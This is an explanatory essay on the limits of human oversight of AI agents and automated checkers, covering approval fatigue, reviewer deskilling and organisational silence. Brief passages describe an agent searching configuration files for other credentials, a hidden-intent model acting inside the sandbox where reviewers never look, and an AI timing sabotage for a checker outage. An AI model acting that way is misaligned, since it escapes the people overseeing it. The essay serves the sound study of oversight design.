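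Load can also rise for one role while it falls for another. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 59.8 per cent more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. It began requiring authors to review, and the number of reviewers more than doubled, so each had fewer papers on average. The rule did not cover area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews and help make the decision. Their number grew by only 31.9 per cent, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1, according to calculations in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). The total number of reviewers can therefore grow faster than submissions while the load on the people who decide gets heavier, though these figures don't show whether decisions got worse.

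### Approval fatigue and automation bias

A large number of requests leaves reviewers less time for each decision and changes how they read each request. After many routine requests, people can start approving new ones without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Automation bias leads people to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it does not flag. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to be aware of this bias.

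Fatigue and automation bias need different remedies, though people often treat them as the same problem. A tired reviewer would probably do better after a break, or with a tenth of the requests. Cutting the load would do little for a reviewer with automation bias, who may be fresh and have only one case to check, but checks it less carefully because the tool has marked it safe.

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey surveyed the research on automation bias in 2010. According to Gan and Gan's summary, they found that experts show the bias too, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Holding people accountable may work better. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less bias.

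Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make both failures more likely. Someone who uses an agent has to supervise it while trying to finish a job. To judge one request properly, she would have to follow the agent's reasoning, its plan, the tools it picked and the data it passed to them, all of which appear faster than she can read. People also agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view, and an approval prompt always shows the agent's choice first. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop is worthwhile only if that person can independently see what is happening inside it. Their position paper draws on earlier research, so it is more useful for explaining why oversight might fail than for estimating how often it does.

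By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for approval before every file change and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent.

Kasneci and Kasneci warned that approvals alone do not show whether anyone read the requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests that would otherwise interrupt the user, so most requests are probably harmless.

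Telling careful approval from careless approval requires inserting a request that reviewers should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

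Approval fatigue seems to explain the drop from 17 to 5 per cent, but it cannot be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, because five out of six did so even early on. They may have trusted the agent, or already been in the habit of approving prompts in their own work. They also had little to lose, since the project was not theirs, and a developer guarding her own company's database would probably do better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Even allowing for all this, 13.6 per cent is very low.

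Many users deal with the load by turning off requests for permission. By June 2026 about 48 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that in practice let the agent run almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python".

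New users of Claude Code let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some of them have apparently switched from checking every step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention.

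### When more oversight makes a system less safe

If reviewers tire, they may catch fewer dangerous actions when asked to check every action than when asked to check only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) makes this idea precise for coding agents.

In his model, a piece of software called a guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human. A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it pass, or because the human approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss. It also gives the human more to read, which increases the second kind. The model puts the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at

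r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far and C is her capacity. She catches everything up to request C. After that, every further request costs her two percentage points, until she catches only one danger in five. With a capacity of 25, she is 60 per cent reliable at the 45th request and 20 per cent reliable from the 65th on.

For the test, Turan collected 125 possible actions of a coding agent and labelled them himself, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions the guard should block. He deliberately chose many difficult cases. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. He then simulated the reviewer and varied the threshold.

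| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the human was worse than sending about two thirds.

Fatigue alone does not produce this result. Even the exhausted reviewer in the model catches a fifth of the dangers she sees, so each extra review still catches something on average. Holding actions back pays off only if most of them are harmless, and one can work out how well the guard has to sort. Take a capacity of 25 and assume that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the sequence. Over all 125 requests the reviewer's average reliability is 48.5 per cent. Over 80 requests, which is 64 per cent of the total, it is 64.5 per cent.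 Sending 80 is therefore better if those 80 contain more than about 75 per cent of the dangerous actions (48.5 divided by 64.5). A guard that picked at random would include 64 per cent. It needs to be moderately better than chance, which is not a high bar, but an organisation whose guard falls short of it would do better to send everything. (Turan's own figures for sending everything are slightly worse than an even spread would give, presumably because more of his dangerous actions come late in the list.)

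Turan acknowledges that no human reviewer took part and that the result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. He credits earlier researchers with the idea of a reviewer who tires. The curve includes no breaks, and it starts with a perfect reviewer, which he calls optimistic. Anthropic's testers started with a success rate of 17 per cent, not 100. Their rate fell to under a third of its starting level, not far from the model's fall to a fifth. The model's assumption that attention declines is probably correct, but the testers' results suggest that its starting level is far too high.

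It also needs someone to define "dangerous". People differ on the definition, and an organisation chooses how much risk to accept when it sets the threshold. Turan had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three roles played by one model are a weak substitute for three people, but real reviewers are also unlikely to agree completely.

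### Ways to reduce the load

#### Escalating only high-impact actions

The obvious response to Turan's result is to send reviewers only the actions that could do serious harm. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* sets out this principle for the company's coding agent, Codex. Low-risk actions should go through without friction, and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. If too many routine actions still cross the sandbox's boundary, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends moving the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

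If the team of six saw only the 200 most serious of its 800 decisions, it could spend nine minutes on each. But a person or program has to pick the 200 before anyone has looked closely, and no reviewer will see a dangerous action that ends up among the other 600. Steps that are harmless individually can also add up to something serious. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model which hides its intentions may act inside the sandbox, where their reviewer never looks.

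#### Sampling

A team could instead choose decisions at random and examine them thoroughly. Five per cent of 800 is 40, which leaves 45 minutes for each. This suits mistakes that recur and that the organisation can undo. If an agent makes the same kind of mistake 60 times, the chance that a five per cent sample includes at least one instance is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If it makes a catastrophic mistake once, the chance is 5 per cent, and even then the reviewer may see it only after the damage is done.

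Bodkin and colleagues propose a version of this for AI research. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the team would have to stop developing it, and hold any release that depends on it, until somebody could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release. People would not know which work the auditors might pick, which should also lead them to read more of what they approve. The 1996 experiment on accountability makes this plausible, but Bodkin and colleagues have not tested it. Explaining a change also shows only a general understanding of it, and someone who understands it well can still have missed a single bad line.

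#### Reviewing plans

One plan can replace dozens of permission requests, and people seem to read plans. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. A developer can judge a plan because it describes what the agent is trying to do, whereas a single command may mean little out of context. Not every rejection is about safety, since many users presumably just wanted a different feature.

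Agents depart from their plans, often when something goes wrong midway. Anthropic describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Its plan would not have mentioned the search, because the agent did not know about the error when it started. Mitchell and colleagues report research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A team that approves plans still needs a way to stop an agent that departs from its plan.

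#### Automated review

Another AI increasingly does the checking. Anthropic introduced "auto mode" in March 2026 and made it the default for several kinds of account in August. A separate model checks risky actions, blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and refers to the user only after repeated blocks. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the commands, while the model stopped 89 per cent of the same commands and did not get worse as sessions went on. The model blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six that the model had let through, so adding these testers to the automated check would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

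OpenAI's reviewer reduces interruptions just as much. It rejected seven of the 720 actions in the snapshot that left the sandbox, and only three of those seven ended with a question to the user. It refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

This is strong evidence for routine approvals, even though it comes from companies with something to sell. It is much weaker evidence about whether automated review can replace a person who pays attention. Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the cases it missed, the check usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every request carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

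Automated review also leaves people with work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers with follow-up interviews, found that 89 per cent of respondents check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid. It found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulties that volume creates. The interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review because they already have too much to review.

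Developers may also set such a reviewer to overlook more faults. In a post about its code-review tool, OpenAI says it accepted finding a modestly smaller share of faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a tool that annoys them. That is sensible for a product, but it makes the number of faults reported depend partly on users' patience. Automation bias also recurs here, because people who know that a machine has checked the code have a reason to look less closely. If they stop checking altogether, they may lose the skill to do it.

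These remedies can be combined. The team of six could let an automated reviewer handle routine requests, spend 12 minutes on each of the 100 decisions with the highest stakes, and use its remaining 600 minutes to examine 20 of the others, chosen at random, for half an hour each. The random checks are easy to cut when time is short, but without them nobody would learn what the automated reviewer lets through. Even with this combination, 680 of the 800 daily decisions would take effect without a person reading them.

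## Do reviewers keep their skill when machines do most of the checking?

People who rarely check anything themselves may be unable to do it when the machine that checks for them fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating an industrial plant leaves its operators two jobs, watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Both require skills that operators used to get from running the plant by hand.

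Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. After years of watching a screen, experienced operators may handle the plant like beginners. They also usually take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than on a normal day. People also find it hard to recall knowledge they seldom use.

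Bainbridge also worried that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on their experience of running manual ones, which their successors would never have. Today's senior code reviewers are in a similar position, because they learned to read code before AI wrote most of it. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and add that newcomers who delegate from the start may never build the skills that supervision needs. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

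When machines do most of the checking, an organisation risks losing verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without their usual automated checker. A reviewer who misses such errors may have lost the skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but no longer make the effort. Her results could look the same in all three cases, but training would help only in the first two.

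### Doctors who use AI on some days

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors performed without the software after getting used to it. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021, and from then on it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 points).

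*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. This study shows a decline but not its cause, because more than the software changed that winter. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The decline persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

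It is also odd that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations with the software switched on, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. In trials, such software usually raises the rate by about eight points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials overstate the benefit, because doctors in them may do worse than usual on the days without AI. A change in the patients would explain the figure just as well. Rates also fell the most at the centres where they had been highest, which often happens by chance after a run of unusually good results.

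Three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. That would be a loss of effort rather than skill, and people can recover effort much faster.

A Norwegian trial fits this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before and 27.2 per cent afterwards, not a significant change. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using it altogether.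 But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software while they had it, and may never have relied on it. The margin of error also allows for a fall of about five percentage points.

Learning with AI may even improve skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with detection software later did better on quality measures than conventionally trained ones, though the study included only six doctors.

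### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Flight simulators allow a cleaner measurement, because researchers can give every pilot the same task. Gan and Gan summarise several such studies. In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual precision approach than total experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues found a similar link in 2010. In 2014 Casner and colleagues reported that pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

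Casner's result is the most relevant to AI reviewers, whose work is almost entirely thinking. A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues also found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

The link with recent practice does not prove that practice made the difference, because the pilots were not randomly assigned to fly more or less by hand. Some may fly by hand often because they are good at it. The result is still plausible, and aviation regulators have acted on it.

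### Programmers who learn with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether people acquire a skill in the first place, which is a different question from whether they keep it. Fifty-two software developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The developers who had the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

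The group with AI was not significantly faster either. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing faults, which is what a reviewer of AI-written code must do. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

The study assigned the assistant at random, so the assistant very probably caused the difference. But the study measured what people learned about one new library in about an hour. It cannot show whether working reviewers lose a skill they already have, or how large the gap would be after a year.

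How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. Four participants who let it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, close to the average without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood it scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better approaches may have attracted more curious or able people.

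Larger trials also suggest that the effect on skill depends on how the AI helps. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about 1,000 high-school students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. In another, 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation. An organisation could train reviewers in the second way by having them look for the error before the AI comments on their answer.

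Gan and Gan acknowledge that the findings from medicine and aviation do not establish that human reviewers of AI lose their skill. To find out, they propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing each team without it.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They use a mathematical model to show how an organisation could lose verification capacity even if nobody in it is careless.

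In the model, evidence about a possible error comes from three sources: what anyone could see without special training (the baseline), the reviewer's trained skill, and the automated checker. Their strengths add up:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The sensitivity index d′ measures how different faulty and sound cases look to the reviewer. In the underlying model, she scores every case by how suspicious it seems. The scores of sound cases form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of faulty cases form an equally wide curve centred on d′. She flags every case that scores above a cut-off. If she is allowed to wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound cases (false alarms), the cut-off is 1.645, and her detection rate is the share of faulty cases that score above it.

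The formula shows how much trained skill adds with different checkers. The table uses strengths from the model's illustration: 0.25 for the baseline, 2.46 for skill, 2.25 for a weak checker and 16 for a strong one.

| Automated checker | Errors detected without trained skill | Errors detected with trained skill | Gain from skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 50% | 37 points |
| Weak | 47% | 72% | 25 points |
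| Strong | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.5 points |

While a strong checker works, trained skill adds half a percentage point. Keeping that skill costs money, because people must spend time training or doing by hand what AI could do faster. An organisation that weighs this cost against the errors that skill prevents will therefore keep less skill when it has a better checker. It knows that the checker may fail, but gives this little weight because failure is rare.

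Gan and Gan then simulated three organisations over many periods. Skill fades by 15 per cent each period, and the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time in the long run. Each organisation bears the full harm from missed errors and foresees the loss of skill. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
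|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration and did not estimate from any real organisation, so the figures show only that the effect could be large.

Buying the best checker is still sensible in this model. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. This becomes riskier if errors cluster when the checker is down. For example, a software change could both introduce faults and leave the checker unable to analyse the work. An AI system attempting sabotage could wait for the start of an outage, when 78.5 per cent of errors get through.

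Real companies may also keep less skill than the organisations in the model, because others bear part of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm detects 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for one that bears all of it.

The result depends on the checker being a substitute for reviewers' skill. If reviewers need expertise to make sense of the checker's warnings, a better checker could make their expertise more valuable. That may well be true of some tools, so an organisation would have to test whether it is true of its own.

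### How much skill is enough?

An organisation could set a minimum instead of weighing costs. Suppose it wants reviewers to detect 90 per cent of errors without the checker, with 5 per cent false alarms. The false-alarm limit puts the cut-off 1.645 standard deviations above the average sound case. For 90 per cent of faulty cases to score above the cut-off, the average faulty case must lie another 1.282 standard deviations higher. Adding the two, with more decimals, gives

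d′ = 1.64485 + 1.28155 ≈ 2.926

The square of this is 8.56. Subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves a required reviewer skill of 8.31, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the intermediate checker keeps. If the organisation accepted 20 per cent false alarms, a skill of 4.26 would be enough. Reviewers would then hold up one sound case in five, which may be tolerable during a short outage.

A seeded-error test can show whether reviewers meet the standard. The organisation plants errors among cases that experts have verified, and asks reviewers to find them without the checker. A reviewer who flags 70 of 100 faulty cases and 10 of 100 sound ones has a d′ of about 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81, well short of 2.926. The test has to include sound cases because a reviewer who flags everything would find every error. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts used the same idea.

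To test reviewers of research done by AI, Gan and Gan suggest planting a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data that has leaked into the training data. Repeating the exercise with the automated checker switched on shows how much the checker helps them. Scoring the checker alone on fresh cases can reveal that it has stopped detecting errors.

The method measures only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. It also needs many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish the intermediate organisation's 1.65 from the required 2.93 but too large to detect the skill lost in a single period.

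Passing the test today is also not enough if an outage lasts. Suppose the required capability is 1, people lose 10 per cent of it each period, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps four periods later. The team must meet the standard in the period of the failure and in the next three. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left in the last of these periods, it must start with

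1 / 0.9³ = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

Applying this to the skill of 8.31 gives a starting stock of 11.4, which corresponds to detecting about 96 per cent of errors. Under these assumptions, a team has to start at that detection rate to avoid falling below 90 per cent during the four periods.

The loss rate and the delay are hypothetical, and an organisation would have to measure its own. It needs a smaller stock if trainees are about to qualify or if reviewers get practice by checking manually during the outage, and a larger one if reviewers resign.

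### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

American regulators already require practice in two professions. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours on shift before returning. All licence holders take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

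A pilot can satisfy that rule while the autopilot flies almost everything in between. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Gan and Gan suggest that AI reviewers could do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular tests without the checker, and return under supervision if they fall below the minimum. Matching the reactor operators' seven eight-hour shifts would take 56 hours a quarter, about a sixth of the time available to someone who reviews for five hours a day. Much less may be enough, but only test results could show that. In the simulation, requiring reviewers to be able to detect half of all errors during any outage raised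 costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the best checker and did not raise them for the other two.

Reactors change little from one quarter to the next, whereas new AI models can make new kinds of mistake. A reviewer who practises on last year's cases could therefore stay formally qualified but be unprepared for current work. Bainbridge saw a related limit in simulators, which cannot reproduce faults nobody knows about. She wanted operators to learn general strategies and practise solving problems, because written procedures cannot cover every case.

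Letting reviewers practise unaided on live decisions could also be dangerous. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did, so turning it off to give people practice would let more through. It is safer for the reviewer to record her verdict first and for the checker to run before anything takes effect. She then gets practice and learns what the checker caught that she missed, though this adds some delay.

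Practice rules would probably work for AI reviewers if the organisation based them mainly on test results and updated the cases with each new generation of models. Hours of practice are easier to count, but Bainbridge noted that operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Doing without a human reserve

According to Gan and Gan, an organisation may need only a small human reserve, or none, if it can deal with a failed checker in time by using a second one, delaying the decision or suspending the service. They therefore do not argue that people should do as much of the checking as possible.

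Bainbridge made a similar distinction between a plant, which should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap, and an aircraft, which someone has to keep flying. Most decisions to release a model are like the plant, since a developer can wait for the checker to come back if someone has the authority to delay the launch. A system that hospitals or banks already depend on is more like the aircraft.

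A second checker helps only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Two reviewers built on the same AI model may miss the same errors, and one outage at the supplier could stop both.

These alternatives may be the only realistic choice when standards are very strict. In the model, reviewers working without the checker would need a skill of 15.5 to detect 99 per cent of sabotage attempts with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. That is more than six times the skill the intermediate organisation keeps.

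An organisation will not delay or suspend anything until somebody notices that the checker has failed. An outage is obvious, but a checker that still runs and no longer detects a new model's errors just reports fewer problems, which looks like good news. Planting fresh errors for the checker to find can expose the failure. This takes much of the skill that the organisation had hoped to do without, because someone has to work out what mistakes the new model might make and confirm that the planted ones really are mistakes.

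## Why do people who see a danger stay silent or go unheard?

A reviewer who finds a serious fault still has to tell someone, and someone with authority has to act. Researchers have studied how both steps fail in hospitals, factories and the American space programme, where official inquiries produced far better records than AI companies have published so far.

### Why a quiet team may not be a safe one

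Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors, but in a 1996 study she found that they seemed to make more. She studied eight units, picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators searched for errors that had harmed patients or could have done so, by reading charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days across the units. Of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 159 also returned a survey about their unit. Units that rated their nurse manager highly as a coach tended to have more detected errors. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, according to a summary of the study, Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

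Edmondson argued that the error count depended on both how many errors people made and how willing they were to reveal them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors a month and reveals 16, while another makes 40 and reveals 4. Judged by revealed errors, the first looks four times as dangerous, although it makes half as many errors.

Some of her other results support this. Good coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that came to light only because staff volunteered them, but 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error figures, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units, who said that after a mistake she "was made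 to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, managers talked to staff about their own mistakes.

With only eight units, correlations of 0.79 and 0.31 could easily differ by chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she had no measure of the errors people actually made, so she could not show that the open units were safer.

A later study of nursing units, described in the review *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, found that units that worked harder at spotting and discussing safety problems reported fewer medication errors. Among units that did little of this, those where staff had more trust in their manager reported more errors. A low count could therefore mean that a unit has good safety practices, or that its staff don't trust their manager enough to report errors.

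Edmondson went on to study what she called psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors and raise concerns without being punished. She distinguished it from closeness, because members of close-knit groups may be reluctant to disagree. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), she surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, asking, for example, whether their team often held mistakes against people. She also asked 135 managers who received the teams' work to rate how well each team learned and performed.

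Psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the variation between teams in how much members said they sought feedback, discussed errors and tried to improve. When outside managers rated this behaviour, the figure was 35 per cent. Teams that did more of it also got better performance ratings. After Edmondson took this behaviour into account, psychological safety no longer predicted performance, which suggests that safety helps by getting people to talk about problems. Teams with a supportive leader and enough information and resources felt safer.

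The survey covered one firm at one point in time, so success may also have made teams feel safe. Performance meant satisfying customers, which is very different from preventing a disaster. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply accident research to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They note that studies of diverse and psychologically safe teams have measured productivity and profit more often than safety.

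Edmondson found large differences between teams in the same organisation both times. An AI company could therefore get a reassuring average from a staff survey even if the one team that tests for biological risks is afraid of its manager.

The number of safety concerns that staff report is just as ambiguous. A company that receives two in three months cannot tell whether little is wrong or staff are afraid to report problems. An independent audit would help. If auditors find 20 faults and staff had already reported 5, staff are probably reporting about a quarter of such faults. But the auditors would still have to ask about the other 15, because staff may have kept quiet about them or never noticed them.

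### How NASA got used to damaged O-rings

Edmondson thought people would be more likely to reveal an error if they believed their team could use the information, though her evidence for this was mixed. Someone might reasonably doubt that a warning would be used. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

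The best-known study of people coming to accept a known danger is about the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Rubber-like O-rings were supposed to seal the joints of its booster rockets, but one joint failed to seal and hot gas burned through the booster's wall.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for years and in 1996 published a book about the decision to launch Challenger. She found a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety rule comes to seem acceptable because no disaster has followed. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains how she developed the concept.

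When engineers inspected the boosters after a flight and found that gas had eroded an O-ring, they at first treated the damage as a sign of danger. They analysed it, set a numerical limit on the erosion the joint could tolerate, and reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. The next mission returned safely, and the decision became a precedent. They repeated these steps launch after launch and gradually accepted more erosion.

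The warnings looked weaker at the time than they do in hindsight. Sometimes several flights without damage followed a repair, and sometimes the damage had a cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Later, damage became so common that people took it for granted. In 1985, after extensive damage on one mission, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. The project manager waived it before every remaining flight up to Challenger, without repairing the joint.

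The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to this use of past success. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) recounts Feynman's comparison with a bridge. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was never meant to crack, just as the O-rings were never meant to erode.

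NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch. Feynman looked at past performance and estimated 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last mission, shuttles had flown 24 times without such a loss. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 per cent (0.99²⁴) if Feynman was right and close to 100 per cent if the managers were, so the record did very little to show which estimate was correct. The risk would have had to be about 12 per cent per flight for the chance of such a run to fall below one in 20.

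NASA had several bodies that could have prevented the Challenger disaster, but none did. Vaughan blames the way information travelled. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued over thick packages of charts for a whole day. By the time the case reached the top, it had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts had disappeared. Outside safety regulators heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already called it serious. Cost also influenced what people noticed. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster with a failed parachute sank and was expensive to replace.

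### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted record cold. Allan McDonald worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters. He recalls in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that he heard the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) and worried about the seals. Thiokol's engineers hurriedly put together their data for an emergency teleconference with NASA. Thirty-four people joined the call from three places.

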